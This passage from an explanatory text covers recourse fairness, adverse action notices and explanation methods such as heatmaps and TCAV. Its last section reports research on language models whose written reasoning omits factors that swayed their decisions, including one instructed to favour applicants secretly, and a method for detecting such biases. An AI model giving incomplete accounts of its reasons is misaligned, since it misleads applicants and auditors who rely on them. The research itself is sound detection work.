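Race and sex are obvious candidates for the list of fixed inputs. Fang and colleagues fix an input by giving it a penalty weight of 100 million. Their measure takes the square root of the weights, so changing a fixed input by one unit carries the same penalty as changing an input of weight 1 by 10,000 units, and the search will never change the fixed input.

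Holding sex fixed is sensible for advice, since telling a woman that the bank would have approved her as a man gives her nothing to do. But it also removes the bias from the explanation. Suppose the model takes 0.05 off every woman's score, and the applicant would have scored 0.51 as a man and got the loan. With sex fixed, the program's advice is to repay $5,000. The advice would work, but she wouldn't learn from it that a man with her finances would not have needed it. An auditor could read 10,000 such explanations without finding sex in any of them, whether or not the model used it.

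An auditor can use the same calculation to test for discrimination by changing only the applicant's sex, as Arcuschin and colleagues changed only religion. She should record the scores as well as the decisions, because a penalty of 0.05 for women lowers every female applicant's score but reverses the decision only for those who score between 0.45 and 0.50.

Wachter and her co-authors noted that a counterfactual in which race changes is evidence that race affected the decision, but that one in which race stays the same is not evidence that race had no effect. Even a search that is free to change race may report a smaller change to another input instead.

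Changing only the applicant's sex finds only direct bias. If the model penalises women's colleges but does not use sex, her score will stay at 0.46. Counterfactual fairness is a stricter test. Popoola and Sheppard define it as requiring the prediction to stay the same when the protected attribute changes "in a causally consistent way", so the auditor must also change whatever would have been different as a result. As a man, the applicant would not have gone to a women's college, and if employers underpay women, he might have earned $4,000 more.

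| What the auditor changes | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.46 | Refused |
| Sex and college | 0.51 | Approved |
| Sex, college and income | 0.53 | Approved |

Each row depends on a claim about causes that the bank's data cannot settle. The bank might accept the second row and dispute the third, arguing that people repay loans out of the income they have. The advice program avoids this argument only because it would also treat her college as fixed, since she cannot change where she studied. Its advice therefore leaves out both sex and the proxy.

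### The same refusal rate and a longer way back

Advice can also reveal a bias that doesn't show in approval rates. Suppose a bank refuses 40 of 100 applicants in each of two groups, and so meets demographic parity. Refused applicants fall short of the pass mark by an average of 10 points in the first group and 30 points in the second. If repaying $200 of debt gains one point, reversing a refusal costs an average of $2,000 in the first group and $6,000 in the second. For people who can put aside $200 a month, that would take 10 months in the first group and 30 months in the second.

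Researchers have proposed several definitions of fair recourse. In *Equalizing Recourse across Groups* (2019), Gupta and colleagues required the refused members of each group to be equally far from approval on average, and trained classifiers to meet this condition. The bank above fails this condition by 20 points. In *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification* (2019), Ustun, Spangher and Liu also checked whether a person has any feasible route to approval. Leaving out people who have no route can make a group's average shortfall look smaller. If ten of the 40 refused people in the second group fall 60 points short because of past bankruptcies that they cannot undo, an analyst who averages only over people with a route will report a shortfall of 20 points ($4,000) for that group instead of 30 points.

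Measuring distance input by input ignores how changing one input can change others. According to Fang and colleagues, Karimi and colleagues argue that a counterfactual shows people where they need to get to but not how to get there. Suppose that repaying $1,000 adds 0.008 to the applicant's score directly and another 0.002 by improving her credit rating. She then needs to repay $4,000 instead of $5,000. Side effects can also lower her score. Moving to a better-paid job would raise her income but reset her time with her employer to zero, and many lenders take that time into account.

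Von Kügelgen, Karimi and colleagues built fairness definitions on this causal view in *On the Fairness of Causal Algorithmic Recourse* (2022). Their group definition compares the average effort people in each group would need to reverse a refusal, after allowing for the side effects of their actions. Their individual definition requires that the same person would have needed equal effort as a member of the other group. For example, a woman scores 0.38 but would have scored 0.45 as a man, once the auditor has adjusted her college and income. If only the direct effect of debt is counted, she has to repay $15,000, but as a man she would have had to repay $6,250. Group averages can be equal despite such differences, because some members may need more effort than they would have in the other group and others less.

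They also showed that fair predictions do not guarantee fair recourse. A man and a woman may have the same score today, but if an extra year of experience raises his pay more than hers, she will need longer to reach the threshold. Changing the model may be the wrong remedy in that case, and they considered social interventions as an alternative.

An unequal distance from approval is not always unfair. Fang and colleagues point out that refused members of one group may be further from approval because they are actually less likely to repay. They treat the gap as a reason to look for a better model, not as proof of discrimination.

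A bank can also improve averages over refused people by refusing more people. Suppose it changes its model to refuse another 20 members of the second group, who fall 3 points short on average. The group's average shortfall drops from 30 points to 21, and the gap between the groups drops from 20 to 11, even though nobody is closer to approval and 20 more people have been refused loans.

### Effort in a set of US mortgages

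Fang and colleagues measured such gaps in real data by linking public mortgage records, which include sex, to Freddie Mac files, which include credit scores and repayments. Their sample contained 9,195 loans made in 2018. They trained a logistic regression, without sex as an input, to predict which borrowers would fall at least 90 days behind on payments. They defined each refused person's effort as the smallest weighted change that would get that person approved.

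The model nearly satisfied demographic parity, but refused women tended to be further from approval than refused men. The largest difference between the shares of women and men below any given level of effort (the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic) averaged 12.5 percentage points over five runs.

The result is less certain than the paper suggests. The statistic varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.093, and it is above zero even for two random samples from the same population, so some of the 12.5 points is due to chance. The data also contain only loans that lenders had granted, as the researchers acknowledge, so the "refused" borrowers are people whom the model would have refused. About 93 per cent of all borrowers kept up their payments, but the model was right only 72 per cent of the time. These figures imply that at least four in five of the people it refused had kept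 up their payments, so few lenders would use it.

Fang and colleagues then retrained the model with a penalty on the difference between women's and men's average effort. At the heaviest penalty, the difference fell by about 60 per cent with little loss of accuracy. They suggest that the new model may have applied a stricter standard to marginal applicants and refused some whom the original approved. If so, part of the reduction may have arisen in the same way as in the example of the 20 extra refusals.

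The causal version of the penalty reduced the difference in average effort much more, by over 90 per cent, though predictions worsened and expected losses rose. But at the lightest penalty, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic fell only from 0.126 to 0.108, and a second measure of the separation rose from 0.314 to 0.375. For a logistic regression, causal effort is plain effort divided by the same number for everyone, unless a limit on some input interferes, so it cannot show that a group is disadvantaged when plain effort does not.

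The study's sample advice shows how much depends on the way effort is scored. A refused applicant with an income of $92,000 received five plans. One required $6,980 more income and another $99,320 more, along with different changes to credit score and debts, but the two plans' effort scores differed by only about 1 per cent. All five also included adding another borrower to the loan. That is easier for someone with a spouse, and marital status is a protected attribute in US lending.

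### From a score to the reasons on a notice

A lender that refuses credit in the United States must send the applicant a notice, usually called an adverse action notice, within 30 days of receiving a complete application. The notice must either state the lender's specific reasons or tell the applicant of the right to request them. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) sets the details in Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The CFPB's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, requires the stated reasons to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". It sets no fixed number of reasons but advises that more than four are unlikely to help.

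The commentary also describes two acceptable ways to choose the reasons when a lender uses a scoring system. Both find the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below average. One uses the average among people who only just passed, and the other uses the average among all applicants. Suppose the pass mark is 100 and the applicant from the women's college has 96 points:

| Factor | Her points | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
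|---|---|---|---|
| Debts | 20 | 24 | 27 |
| University | 26 | 29 | 30 |
| Length of credit history | 22 | 23 | 31 |
| Income | 28 | 25 | 33 |
| Total | 96 | 101 | 121 |

If the bank gives two reasons and compares the applicant with those who just passed, the reasons are debts (4 points below) and university (3 below). If it compares the applicant with all applicants, they are length of credit history (9 below) and debts (7 below), and university comes last. The commentary forbids a lender to leave out any factor that was a principal reason, but the choice of method affects which factors count as principal. The bank can therefore follow the commentary whether it names the proxy, university, or leaves it out. For a scorecard, the calculation is the same as the attribution rule for linear models, and the two methods correspond to two choices of background data.

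A proxy that does appear in the notice may look like an ordinary financial reason. An immigrant who borrowed and repaid for 20 years in another country may have a US credit record that is only two years old. A model that favors long records will therefore tend to give lower scores to people born abroad. The notice will list "length of credit history" as the reason, which is accurate, sounds prudent and may even help predict default, but doesn't reveal any connection with national origin.

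The commentary does not require the lender to provide that context or to explain how or why a factor counted against someone, so a notice can say "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". The lender must also disclose a factor such as "age of automobile", even if the applicant may not see how it relates to creditworthiness. This rule is useful because an odd reason is more likely than a familiar one to make people question it.

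Many lenders combine a score with a loan officer's judgement. If an applicant passes the scoring stage but the officer refuses her, the stated reasons must come from what the officer reviewed. The refusal notice therefore depends on the officer's account of the decision, and people are not always aware of their biases. If the score is borderline and the officer refuses her, the reasons must come from both stages, still with about four in total.

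### Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

A scorecard assigns points to each factor, so anyone with the table can check the lender's stated reasons for a refusal. A complex model has no such points, so the lender has to rely on an attribution tool. One way to test the tool is to change the inputs it identifies, rerun the model, and see whether the score moves more than it does after changes to other inputs.

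For *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (2022), FinRegLab, a US research organisation, and researchers at Stanford University tested explanation tools from seven companies, along with open-source methods, on consumer credit models. Some tools could reliably identify inputs that mattered to a refusal, but none was best for every purpose. A lender therefore cannot assume that its stated reasons are accurate just because it used a well-known method.

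A notice is also harder for these tools to get right than a full explanation, because it lists only about four inputs. If the group differences that Dai and colleagues found in the top five Shapley values also occur in lenders' notices, one group's notices will more often omit an input that mattered to the decision.

Even accurate reasons may be poor advice. Fang and colleagues give the example of past missed payments, which may decide an application but cannot be undone. A change that would reverse the refusal may also be missing from the reasons. In the scorecard example, income would not appear among them when the bank compares the applicant with people who just passed, because she scores above their average on income. Yet a pay rise worth 4 points would get her the loan. Lenders who treat the notice as advice would tell her to work on her debts or, absurdly, her university.

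None of these tests can distinguish a proxy from a legitimate input. A tool that gives "length of credit history" as a reason for refusing the immigrant passes them if the model really used that input. To find the bias, someone has to compare her with other applicants, but a notice covers only one person.

### The law in December 2026

US lenders must give accurate reasons for refusing credit. CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) told lenders that use artificial intelligence not to rely on the checklist in the agency's sample forms when the listed reasons are inaccurate or too vague. For instance, if a lender refused someone because of her profession, "insufficient projected income" would probably not be specific enough. According to CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance*, the agency withdrew this circular and an earlier one on complex algorithms on 12 May 2025. The commentary's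 accuracy requirement still applies because it does not depend on either circular.

A larger change came in 2026, when a rule of 22 April removed the "effects test" from Regulation B. Under that test, someone could challenge a neutral practice that disproportionately harmed a protected group without a good business reason. The rule also states that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not recognise disparate-impact liability. CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002* summarises the rule and lists no change to the duty to send notices. The rule took effect on 21 July, according to CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026).

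Fang and colleagues suggested that applicants might use the effects test to challenge a model that makes recourse harder for one group, but Regulation B no longer supports that argument. The immigrant with the short credit record is still entitled to an accurate reason, but to win a claim under the regulation she too would have to show that the lender treated her differently because of her national origin, and the notice contains no evidence of that.

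Berry (2026), in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*, reported in August that the Federal Trade Commission had also stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims. Opponents are challenging the CFPB's rule in court. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC) describes a case in the District of Columbia that seeks to overturn it. The NCLC also represents the plaintiffs in a second case, which the National Urban League and a Massachusetts group of community developers filed on 29 October, as Rouzer (2026) announced in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*. The Supreme Court held in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act, a separate law that covers home loans, allows disparate-impact claims.

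In a rule of 1 May 2026 on small-business lending, the CFPB also dropped the requirement that lenders report why they refused applications. Researchers will therefore not be able to use those reports to check whether lenders give different reasons depending on the race or sex of a business's owners.

In the European Union, the right to an explanation comes mainly from data protection law, which the Court of Justice interpreted on 27 February 2025 in case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment rated her creditworthiness as insufficient. The court held that she was entitled to a clear account of the procedure and principles actually used to turn her personal data into the result. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. If the company claims the information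 is a trade secret, it must give that information to the regulator or a court, which decides how much she may see.

The court also suggested that it might be enough to tell the person how far different personal data would have changed the result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation. But this may also hide bias, because a company could report what would have happened with lower debts or a higher income without ever testing a different sex or birthplace.

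Article 86 of the EU AI Act adds a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right covers decisions that rely on certain high-risk systems, including those that assess creditworthiness, and that have legal or similarly significant effects. It can apply even if a human makes the final decision, but not where other EU law already provides the same right.

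Article 86 applies from 2 August 2026, but its practical effect is uncertain. According to the National Law Review, an amendment that came into force in July 2026 postponed the obligations for high-risk systems, such as credit assessment, to 2 December 2027. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* specifies that the delay covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter. Article 86 is in the ninth chapter, so the delay does not apply to it directly. However, the rule that classifies credit scoring as high-risk is in one of the postponed sections, so a lender could argue that the right in Article 86 has nothing to apply to until December 2027.

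## Explanations by image region, highlighted word and human concept

A lender can name the inputs that counted against an applicant because its model uses quantities such as debts and income. A model that processes photographs or free text uses pixels and fragments of words instead. To explain a prediction, researchers either highlight the parts of the input that affected it or translate the model's internal activity into concepts that people recognise. People still have to interpret the highlighted parts. Concept methods provide some of that interpretation, but the examples used to define a concept can themselves be biased.

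### Highlighting regions and words

Occlusion, the simplest highlighting method, blanks out one small square of a photograph at a time, reruns the model and records how far the probability of its original answer falls. The squares that cause the largest drops appear brightest on a heatmap. Gradient methods instead calculate how strongly the output would respond to a tiny change in each pixel. Grad-CAM does a similar calculation at a late layer of the network, so it highlights coarse regions.

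*Women also Snowboard* (Burns, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018) used heatmaps to help show that a photo-captioning program guessed people's sex from their surroundings. Men outnumbered women by about three to one in its data, and it described 34 per cent of the women as men but only 4 per cent of the men as women. The researchers divided each photograph into a grid, found the square that mattered most for the word "man" or "woman", and checked whether it lay on the person. It did 42.8 per cent of the time, compared with 21.3 per cent for a randomly chosen point. When it lay elsewhere, it fell more often on umbrellas and suitcases for women, and on trucks and pizzas for men.

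Some captions named the right sex even though the brightest region in the explanation was away from the person. Accuracy figures cannot show this fault. The team then trained a new version to predict a person's sex with low confidence when the person was masked out, and the share of women it described as men fell to 13 per cent.

This success depended on the researchers already suspecting the bias and having an outline of every person to check the heatmaps against. A heatmap also shows which region mattered, but not what about it mattered. If the brightest square lies on a woman, the model may have used her face or her dress, and Burns and colleagues acknowledge that their improved model can use clothing.

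For text, the same methods give each word a score. Occlusion removes a word and reruns the model. Attention methods use the weights a network applies when it combines words. Gradient methods produce many scores per word, because a network represents each word as a long list of numbers and the method scores every number. The analyst then has to combine these scores into one, either by averaging them, which lets positive and negative scores cancel, or by taking their vector norm, which ignores their signs.

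### Turning a concept into a direction

In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) tested whether people could read heatmaps correctly. They trained networks on pictures of cabs, zebras and cucumbers with a caption written in each picture, then worked out whether each network relied more on the picture or the caption. Fifty people who saw the heatmaps correctly identified which the network relied on more 52 per cent of the time, when guessing would have given 50 per cent. They were very confident about as often when they were wrong as when they were right.

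The alternative that Kim and colleagues proposed, called TCAV, lets an analyst ask about a named concept. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, gives the example of asking whether "woman" mattered when a model recognised a doctor. TCAV makes the procedure from the covering-letter example precise:

1. Record the activations, the numbers that the network computes at one internal layer, for photographs that show the concept and for random photographs.
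2. Train a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations. The direction v at right angles to its boundary represents the concept.
3. For each image x in the class of interest, calculate S(x) = ∇h(a(x)) · v. This is the rate at which the class score h rises as the image's activations a(x) move in the direction v.
4. Count how often the rate is positive:

TCAV score = number of images in the class with S(x) > 0 / number of images in the class.

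The score does not measure the size of the effect, so a slight influence on every image gives the same score as a large one. Even a meaningless set of photographs produces a direction and a score. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure, typically 500 times with different random photographs, and keep a concept only if its average score differs significantly from 0.5.

Applying TCAV to two widely used image classifiers showed that the concept "female" was highly relevant to the class "apron", although neither network had a class for sex. Some concepts could be defined with only 30 photographs from a search engine.

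### Who appears in the probe photographs

Suppose an employer's network scores photographs of job applicants. One of its internal numbers, or activations, is 1 if a photograph shows signs of medical work and 0 otherwise. Another is +1 for a man and −1 for a woman. An analyst collects 100 photographs of doctors, 80 of them men, and 100 random photographs of 50 men and 50 women, none of them medical workers. The average activations are (1, 0.6) for the doctors and (0, 0) for the others. She takes the difference between these averages as the "doctor" direction and scales it to length 1, which gives (0.86, 0.51).

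Suppose the network ignores medical work and multiplies the number for sex by 2. Its sensitivity to "doctor" is 0 × 0.86 + 2 × 0.51 = 1.03 for every applicant, so the TCAV score is 1. If she collects photographs of nurses, 80 of them women, the sensitivity to "nurse" is −1.03 and the score is 0. The network appears to favour doctors and penalise nurses, although it is only favouring men.

A trained classifier would weight the two numbers differently, but it would also tend to use sex whenever sex helped separate the photographs. Repeating the procedure 500 times would not reveal the error, because only the random photographs change each time.

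Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Explainability*, call such directions entangled. A direction for one concept is entangled with another if images that show the other concept consistently score higher along it than images that don't. The analyst could test for this by scoring photographs of men and women along her "doctor" direction, where sex alone would add 0.51 for men and subtract 0.51 for women. She could also choose better comparison photographs. If 80 per cent of the random photographs showed men too, the difference between the averages would be (1, 0), and sex would no longer affect the score. In a skin-cancer task, Nicolson and colleagues found that the choice of comparison images substantially changed what a direction meant.

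Kim and colleagues saw a mild case of this when they learned a direction from photographs of chief executives and used it to sort pictures of stripes. The three closest matches were pinstripes, so the direction probably reflected business suits. They suggest using this kind of sorting to find biases in the example photographs.

In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) explained the same scene-recognition network with two different probe datasets to measure how much the choice of dataset matters. Both datasets, ADE20k and Pascal, contain everyday photographs with labelled objects. With ADE20k, the main concepts behind "hockey arena" included grandstand, goal and ice rink. With Pascal, they were plaything and road. A method that labels individual units of the network gave 60 of 123 units very different labels depending on the dataset, including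 one unit that was "pool table" with one dataset and "horse" with the other.

The researchers also learned TCAV directions for 32 concepts from each dataset and compared each concept's two directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. The average similarity was only about 0.08, even though the directions identified their concepts well in both datasets, with average AUCs of 0.92 and 0.88.

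Low similarity does not prove that either direction is wrong, because a network can store the same information in several places. *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models* (Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater, 2026) used short biographies to look for information about gender in BERT, a language model. Two methods found different sets of directions, and each set contained as much usable information about gender as the full representation. But a prediction may depend on one direction and not another, so the choice of direction can still change the explanation.

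High accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a concept direction represents the intended concept. *Evaluate Bias without Manual Test Sets* (2025) describes a tool that uses concept directions to measure bias in language models, and calls it robust to the choice of probe data because its classifiers were over 99 per cent accurate on average. In the employer's case, a classifier could separate doctors from other people perfectly while still relying on a person's sex.

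Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend probe data that resemble the network's training data. This makes sense for scenes, but it is risky when studying bias. If most doctors in the training photographs were men, similar probe photographs would reproduce the imbalance. An analyst who wants to separate profession from sex needs to balance the probe photographs by sex, even if that makes them less typical of the training data.

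Some concepts are also poor explanations because they are harder to recognise than the thing they explain. Ramaswamy and colleagues found that "toilet" and "shower" were harder for a network to learn than "bathroom", so it is doubtful that the network recognised bathrooms by first recognising their fittings. People also struggle with long lists of concepts. In a study with 125 participants, they recognised 72 per cent of the relevant concepts in an image when the explanation used eight concepts, but 57 per cent when it used 32.

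### Labels from another AI model

Labelling thousands of examples by hand is slow, so researchers increasingly get examples or labels from another AI model. The concept then depends on that model's associations. *Unsupervised Concept Vector Extraction for Bias Control in LLMs* (2025) looks for a gender direction using sentences that ChatGPT wrote around stereotypically male or female traits. In half of the data, neutral words replace the explicitly gendered ones. The trait may then be the main clue to gender, so a direction learned from these sentences could partly represent the stereotype. The dataset also includes sentences that contradict the stereotypes, which could reduce this effect.

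A stereotyped word can shift a model's labels even when it has nothing to do with the person. *Guilt by Association* (2026) tested language models with sentences such as "Someone walked past a cosmetics store" and asked for the person's likely gender. Compared with a neutral sentence about walking down the street, these sentences shifted every tested model towards the stereotyped answer. If one of these models labelled texts for a probe dataset, the "female" examples could mention cosmetics stores too often, and an explanation built on them might attribute an effect of shopping to gender.

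AI labels can also be too vague to identify a bias. In *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (2026), an algorithm finds directions that may carry bias, and a separate image classifier names them from the image patches that activate them most. The names fitted simple biases involving colours and backgrounds but were harder to interpret for gender in photographs of faces. One direction responded to blond hair, but the hair was also long, so the direction may have represented shape rather than colour.

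### False cues that nobody suspects

Auditors usually think to test for sex or race, but a proxy nobody has thought of is harder to find. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues tested this in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022) by planting false cues in hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. The cue was a hospital tag, stripes or a blurred background, and it appeared with only one class. In the hand X-rays, for example, the tag marked children who had not reached puberty.

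The researchers confirmed that each model had learned the cue by adding it to images the model had assigned to other classes. They counted a model as faulty if more than 85 per cent of these images switched to the marked class, and as normal if fewer than 10 per cent did. They then applied four heatmap methods, TCAV and a method that finds the most influential training images to the faulty and normal models, and compared the explanations.

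Heatmaps of the faulty models highlighted the tag when it was in the image, but heatmaps of the normal models often did too, which would raise a false alarm. None of the heatmap methods reliably revealed the blur. TCAV detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for those concepts, but not the blur. When they tested only ordinary medical concepts, the faulty and normal models gave similar results.

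In a further experiment, 200 people rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed model, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The researchers warned one group about possible false cues and told the other nothing. These are the median ratings for the faulty model:

| Explanation shown | Not warned | Warned |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
| Heatmap | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 |

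Only people who had both a warning and TCAV rejected the model. The explanations lowered the ratings of people without a warning from 4 to 3, but a rating of 3 would not stop anyone from using the model.

The problem may lie partly in how people read explanations. Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, trained 100 faulty and 100 normal models for each planted cue, then trained a classifier to tell from a single explanation whether the model was faulty. On simple images of shapes, the classifier was right 72 to 83 per cent of the time with heatmaps and 71 to 74 per cent with concepts, against 50 per cent for guessing. Explanations therefore contain information about false cues that people often cannot see. But the classifier had learned from dozens of models with the same planted cue, and an auditor looking for an unknown proxy has no such examples.

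### Three uses of highlighted words

A method that fails to find unknown cues may still be useful for known ones. Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, tested 16 variants of highlighting methods on language models that detect hate speech. They swapped the words for one group with those for another, such as "black" and "white", and measured a prediction's unfairness by how much its probability changed. From each explanation, they took the largest score in absolute value for any of these identity words. They asked whether these scores could identify biased predictions, pick out the fairest model and help train a fairer one.

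Some methods could identify biased predictions. The table shows how strongly the explanation scores correlated with measured unfairness in comments that mention race, for BERT and for Qwen3-4B, a larger language model:

| Method | BERT | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 0.62 | 0.27 |
| Gradient, length of the list | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| Gradient, average of the list | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.21 | 0.02 |

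The gradient method thus worked when the researchers took the length, but not when they averaged. They used the length to score Qwen3-4B's predictions and flagged the half with the highest scores. Average unfairness was 5.0 percentage points in that half and 0.1 in the other. When they asked Qwen3-4B whether racial bias had influenced its answers, it flagged only 86 of 4,000, and those were less unfair on average than the rest.

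Occlusion succeeds partly by construction, because removing the word "black" is much like swapping it for "white". All these scores also require a list of identity words. Wang and colleagues cite earlier evidence that hate-speech models are biased against African-American English, but a comment in that dialect that names no group would contain no identity word to score.

Explanations were unreliable for choosing the fairest model. The researchers compared seven versions of each smaller model and four of each larger one, most of them altered to reduce bias. The swap test, run on a separate set of comments, ranked the versions of the larger models perfectly. No explanation method consistently matched it, and explanations often took more computing power. Wang and colleagues suggest that the alterations also change how the explanations behave, so scores from different versions are not comparable.

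Explanations did help in training, though not on every measure. The researchers added a penalty for relying on identity words:

training loss = prediction error + α × reliance on identity words,

where α sets the strength of the penalty. In one test with BERT, the model's rate of missed toxic comments had differed by 8.9 percentage points between comments about Black and white people. With the penalty, the gap fell to 2.1 points, and accuracy fell only from 79 to 78 per cent. But the gap in false alarms rose from 1.0 to 3.3 points, even when the researchers chose α to keep that gap small.

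Training a model against an explanation can also make that explanation less useful for detecting bias. After such training, attention scores became much worse at identifying biased predictions, especially when the training had used attention. Occlusion and most length-based gradient scores still worked. An auditor should therefore avoid checking a model with the same explanation method that its developer used in training.

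Wang and colleagues also asked six people to judge from explanations how far 48 predictions relied on racial bias. Their judgements correlated best with measured unfairness (0.43) when they saw unsigned occlusion scores. The correlation was only 0.12 with the explanations they rated easiest to understand.

### Checking concept explanations against known effects

A concept explanation of a real CV-screening model can't be checked against the true effect of race, because nobody has the CV that the same person would have written as a member of another race. Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) addressed this in *LIBERTy* by generating the texts. They wrote causal rules, for example that gender affects education and work experience, which affect how strong a candidate is. They drew a fictional applicant from these rules and had the language model GPT-4o write a personal statement with the applicant's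 characteristics. To find the effect of race, they changed the applicant's race, updated everything that depended on it under the rules, and had GPT-4o write a new statement with the same structure and personal details. The difference between a screening model's predictions for the two statements is the effect that an explanation should report.

The benchmark also covers medical self-reports and interviews about workplace violence. Toker and colleagues used it to test eight explanation methods on five models. The best method finds a similar existing text in which the concept has the other value, and compares the model's predictions for the two. Its average error was 0.34, where 0 is perfect, and it put two effects in the right order 74 per cent of the time. Its error was much lower on DeBERTa, a small model trained for these tasks (0.16), than on GPT-4o (0.48). This may be because the method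 finds similar texts with a small network trained for the same tasks. Asking a language model to rewrite the text gave the right order only 49 per cent of the time, about the same as guessing.

In CV screening by GPT-4o, the three concepts with the largest effects were work experience, education and race. The matching method instead identified education, work experience and age, and the rewriting method identified education, work experience and socioeconomic background. An employer who relied on either method's list would not have seen race among the main influences.

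These effects are known only for the artificial texts. The effect of race includes any change in education or experience that race causes under the rules, so an explanation that credits education may describe the same influence at a later step. GPT-4o also worded each characteristic. If it used stereotypes when describing applicants of different races, the benchmark would include the model's response to those stereotypes in the true effect of race.

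## Language models that explain their own decisions

A language model can explain a decision without a separate explanation method. An employer who asks one whether to interview an applicant can also ask for the reasons, and the reply will discuss the CV in ordinary sentences. This explanation can sound convincing even when it leaves out the factor that decided the outcome.

### Why written reasoning is not a record

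A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It passes the text so far through many layers of computation to calculate a probability for every possible next token. The software picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The finished text doesn't include the calculations behind each token.

Suppose a bank gives a model an application from a woman called Emily. Her name slightly changes the numbers inside the model, making "high" a little more likely than "manageable" as the next word in a sentence about her debts. Once the model has written "high", it is more likely to refuse her. If it refuses her, the remark about her debts helped cause the refusal, but the text doesn't mention that her sex influenced that remark.

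Written reasoning can influence a decision and still be incomplete. Arcuschin and colleagues point out that even when a model cannot do a task without writing out its reasoning, the text may leave out some of the information the model uses. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a position paper, argues that such explanations are unlikely to reflect genuine introspection, and notes that the same model can give different answers and different explanations when it runs twice on the same input.

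*Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* (Veldanda, 2026) describes an early study, from 2023, in which Turpin and colleagues tested models on BBQ, a set of questions designed to reveal stereotypes. Many BBQ questions describe two people from different groups and ask which one did something, without giving enough information to tell, so the right answer is "unknown". They found that the models' reasoning often defended a stereotyped answer without mentioning the feature that had influenced it.

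### How training could remove the mention but not the influence

Language models learn to justify decisions from text in which people justify theirs, and loan officers rarely write that they refused someone because she was a woman. Suppose a bank's files contain 1,000 refusals, including 50 of women whom the officers would have approved if they had been men. Every note gives debts or income as the reason, and the officers may even have believed it. A model trained to reproduce these files would learn both to refuse such women and to cite their debts or income.

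This argument is plausible, but it is inferred from how training works, and nobody seems to have published a direct test of it. Such a test would train two copies of a model on the same biased decisions, one with the officers' notes and one with notes that give the true reasons.

Developers then usually train the model further on ratings of its outputs, and raters mark down offensive statements. "Women are a higher risk" would get a low rating, but a refusal that cites debts would not. This training can stop the model from using sex as a factor in its decisions, or only from mentioning it, and someone who rates one text at a time cannot tell which has happened.

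*Aligned but Blind* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) provides some indirect evidence for this effect by comparing models with and without such alignment training. The aligned models appeared unbiased when tested openly but showed more stereotypes in word-association tasks. They also represented race less in their early layers when the context was ambiguous, which may have kept their safeguards from activating. However, these tasks measure word associations rather than reasons for a decision. The mechanism also differs, because failing to register race is not the same as using it without disclosing it.

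### A search for factors the text leaves out

Since nobody can find an omitted factor by reading, Arcuschin and colleagues built a program that changes the inputs and compares the decisions. It needs no access to the model's internal numbers. For loan applications, it works like this:

1. Sort the applications into ten groups of similar ones and show three from each group to another language model, which suggests factors that might sway a biased person. This model does not see any of the decisions.
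2. For each factor, have a language model write two versions of every application, for instance one with "he" and one with "she". Drop the factor if too many pairs also differ in some other way that matters.
3. Drop any factor that the tested model already cites in more than 30 per cent of its ordinary answers.
4. Run the tested model on both versions and collect the pairs in which its decision flips.
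5. Drop the factor if the reasoning cites it in more than 30 per cent of the flipped pairs.
6. Test whether the flips go in one direction more often than chance would explain.

The last step uses McNemar's test. If b pairs flip in one direction and c in the other, the usual statistic is

(|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c).

Suppose 1,000 pairs differ only in the applicant's sex. The model approves only the woman in 90 pairs and only the man in 50, and treats both alike in the rest. Women's approval rate is 4 percentage points higher, and the statistic is 39²/140, or 10.9. Chance alone would produce a value this large about once in 1,000 tests. But testing many factors will produce some large values by chance, so the researchers divide the usual 5 per cent threshold by the number of factors tested. With 80 factors, the threshold is about 0.0006, and this result would narrowly fail to reach significance.

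A factor that passes every step is an unverbalized bias. The program doesn't count a model as citing religion if it only repeats the applicant's religion. It does if the model says religion was "not a factor", so a model that falsely denies using religion is treated as having disclosed it.

To test the program, the researchers instructed one model to favour certain applicants, either secretly or openly. The program found 34 of 40 secret biases and correctly excluded all 40 open ones. It uses a language model to judge whether the reasoning cites a factor, and that model agreed with human annotators on 84 of 100 examples. Most of its errors were reporting a citation where the annotators found none, so the program probably misses some unverbalized biases.

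### Religion and ethnicity in loan applications

The study tested seven models, released between March and November 2025, on three tasks. The models decided whether to interview people for a software engineering job (1,336 CVs), whether to approve loans (2,500 artificial applications) and whether to admit students to a university (1,500 artificial applications). The CVs came from Karvonen and Marks's hiring experiments in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025).

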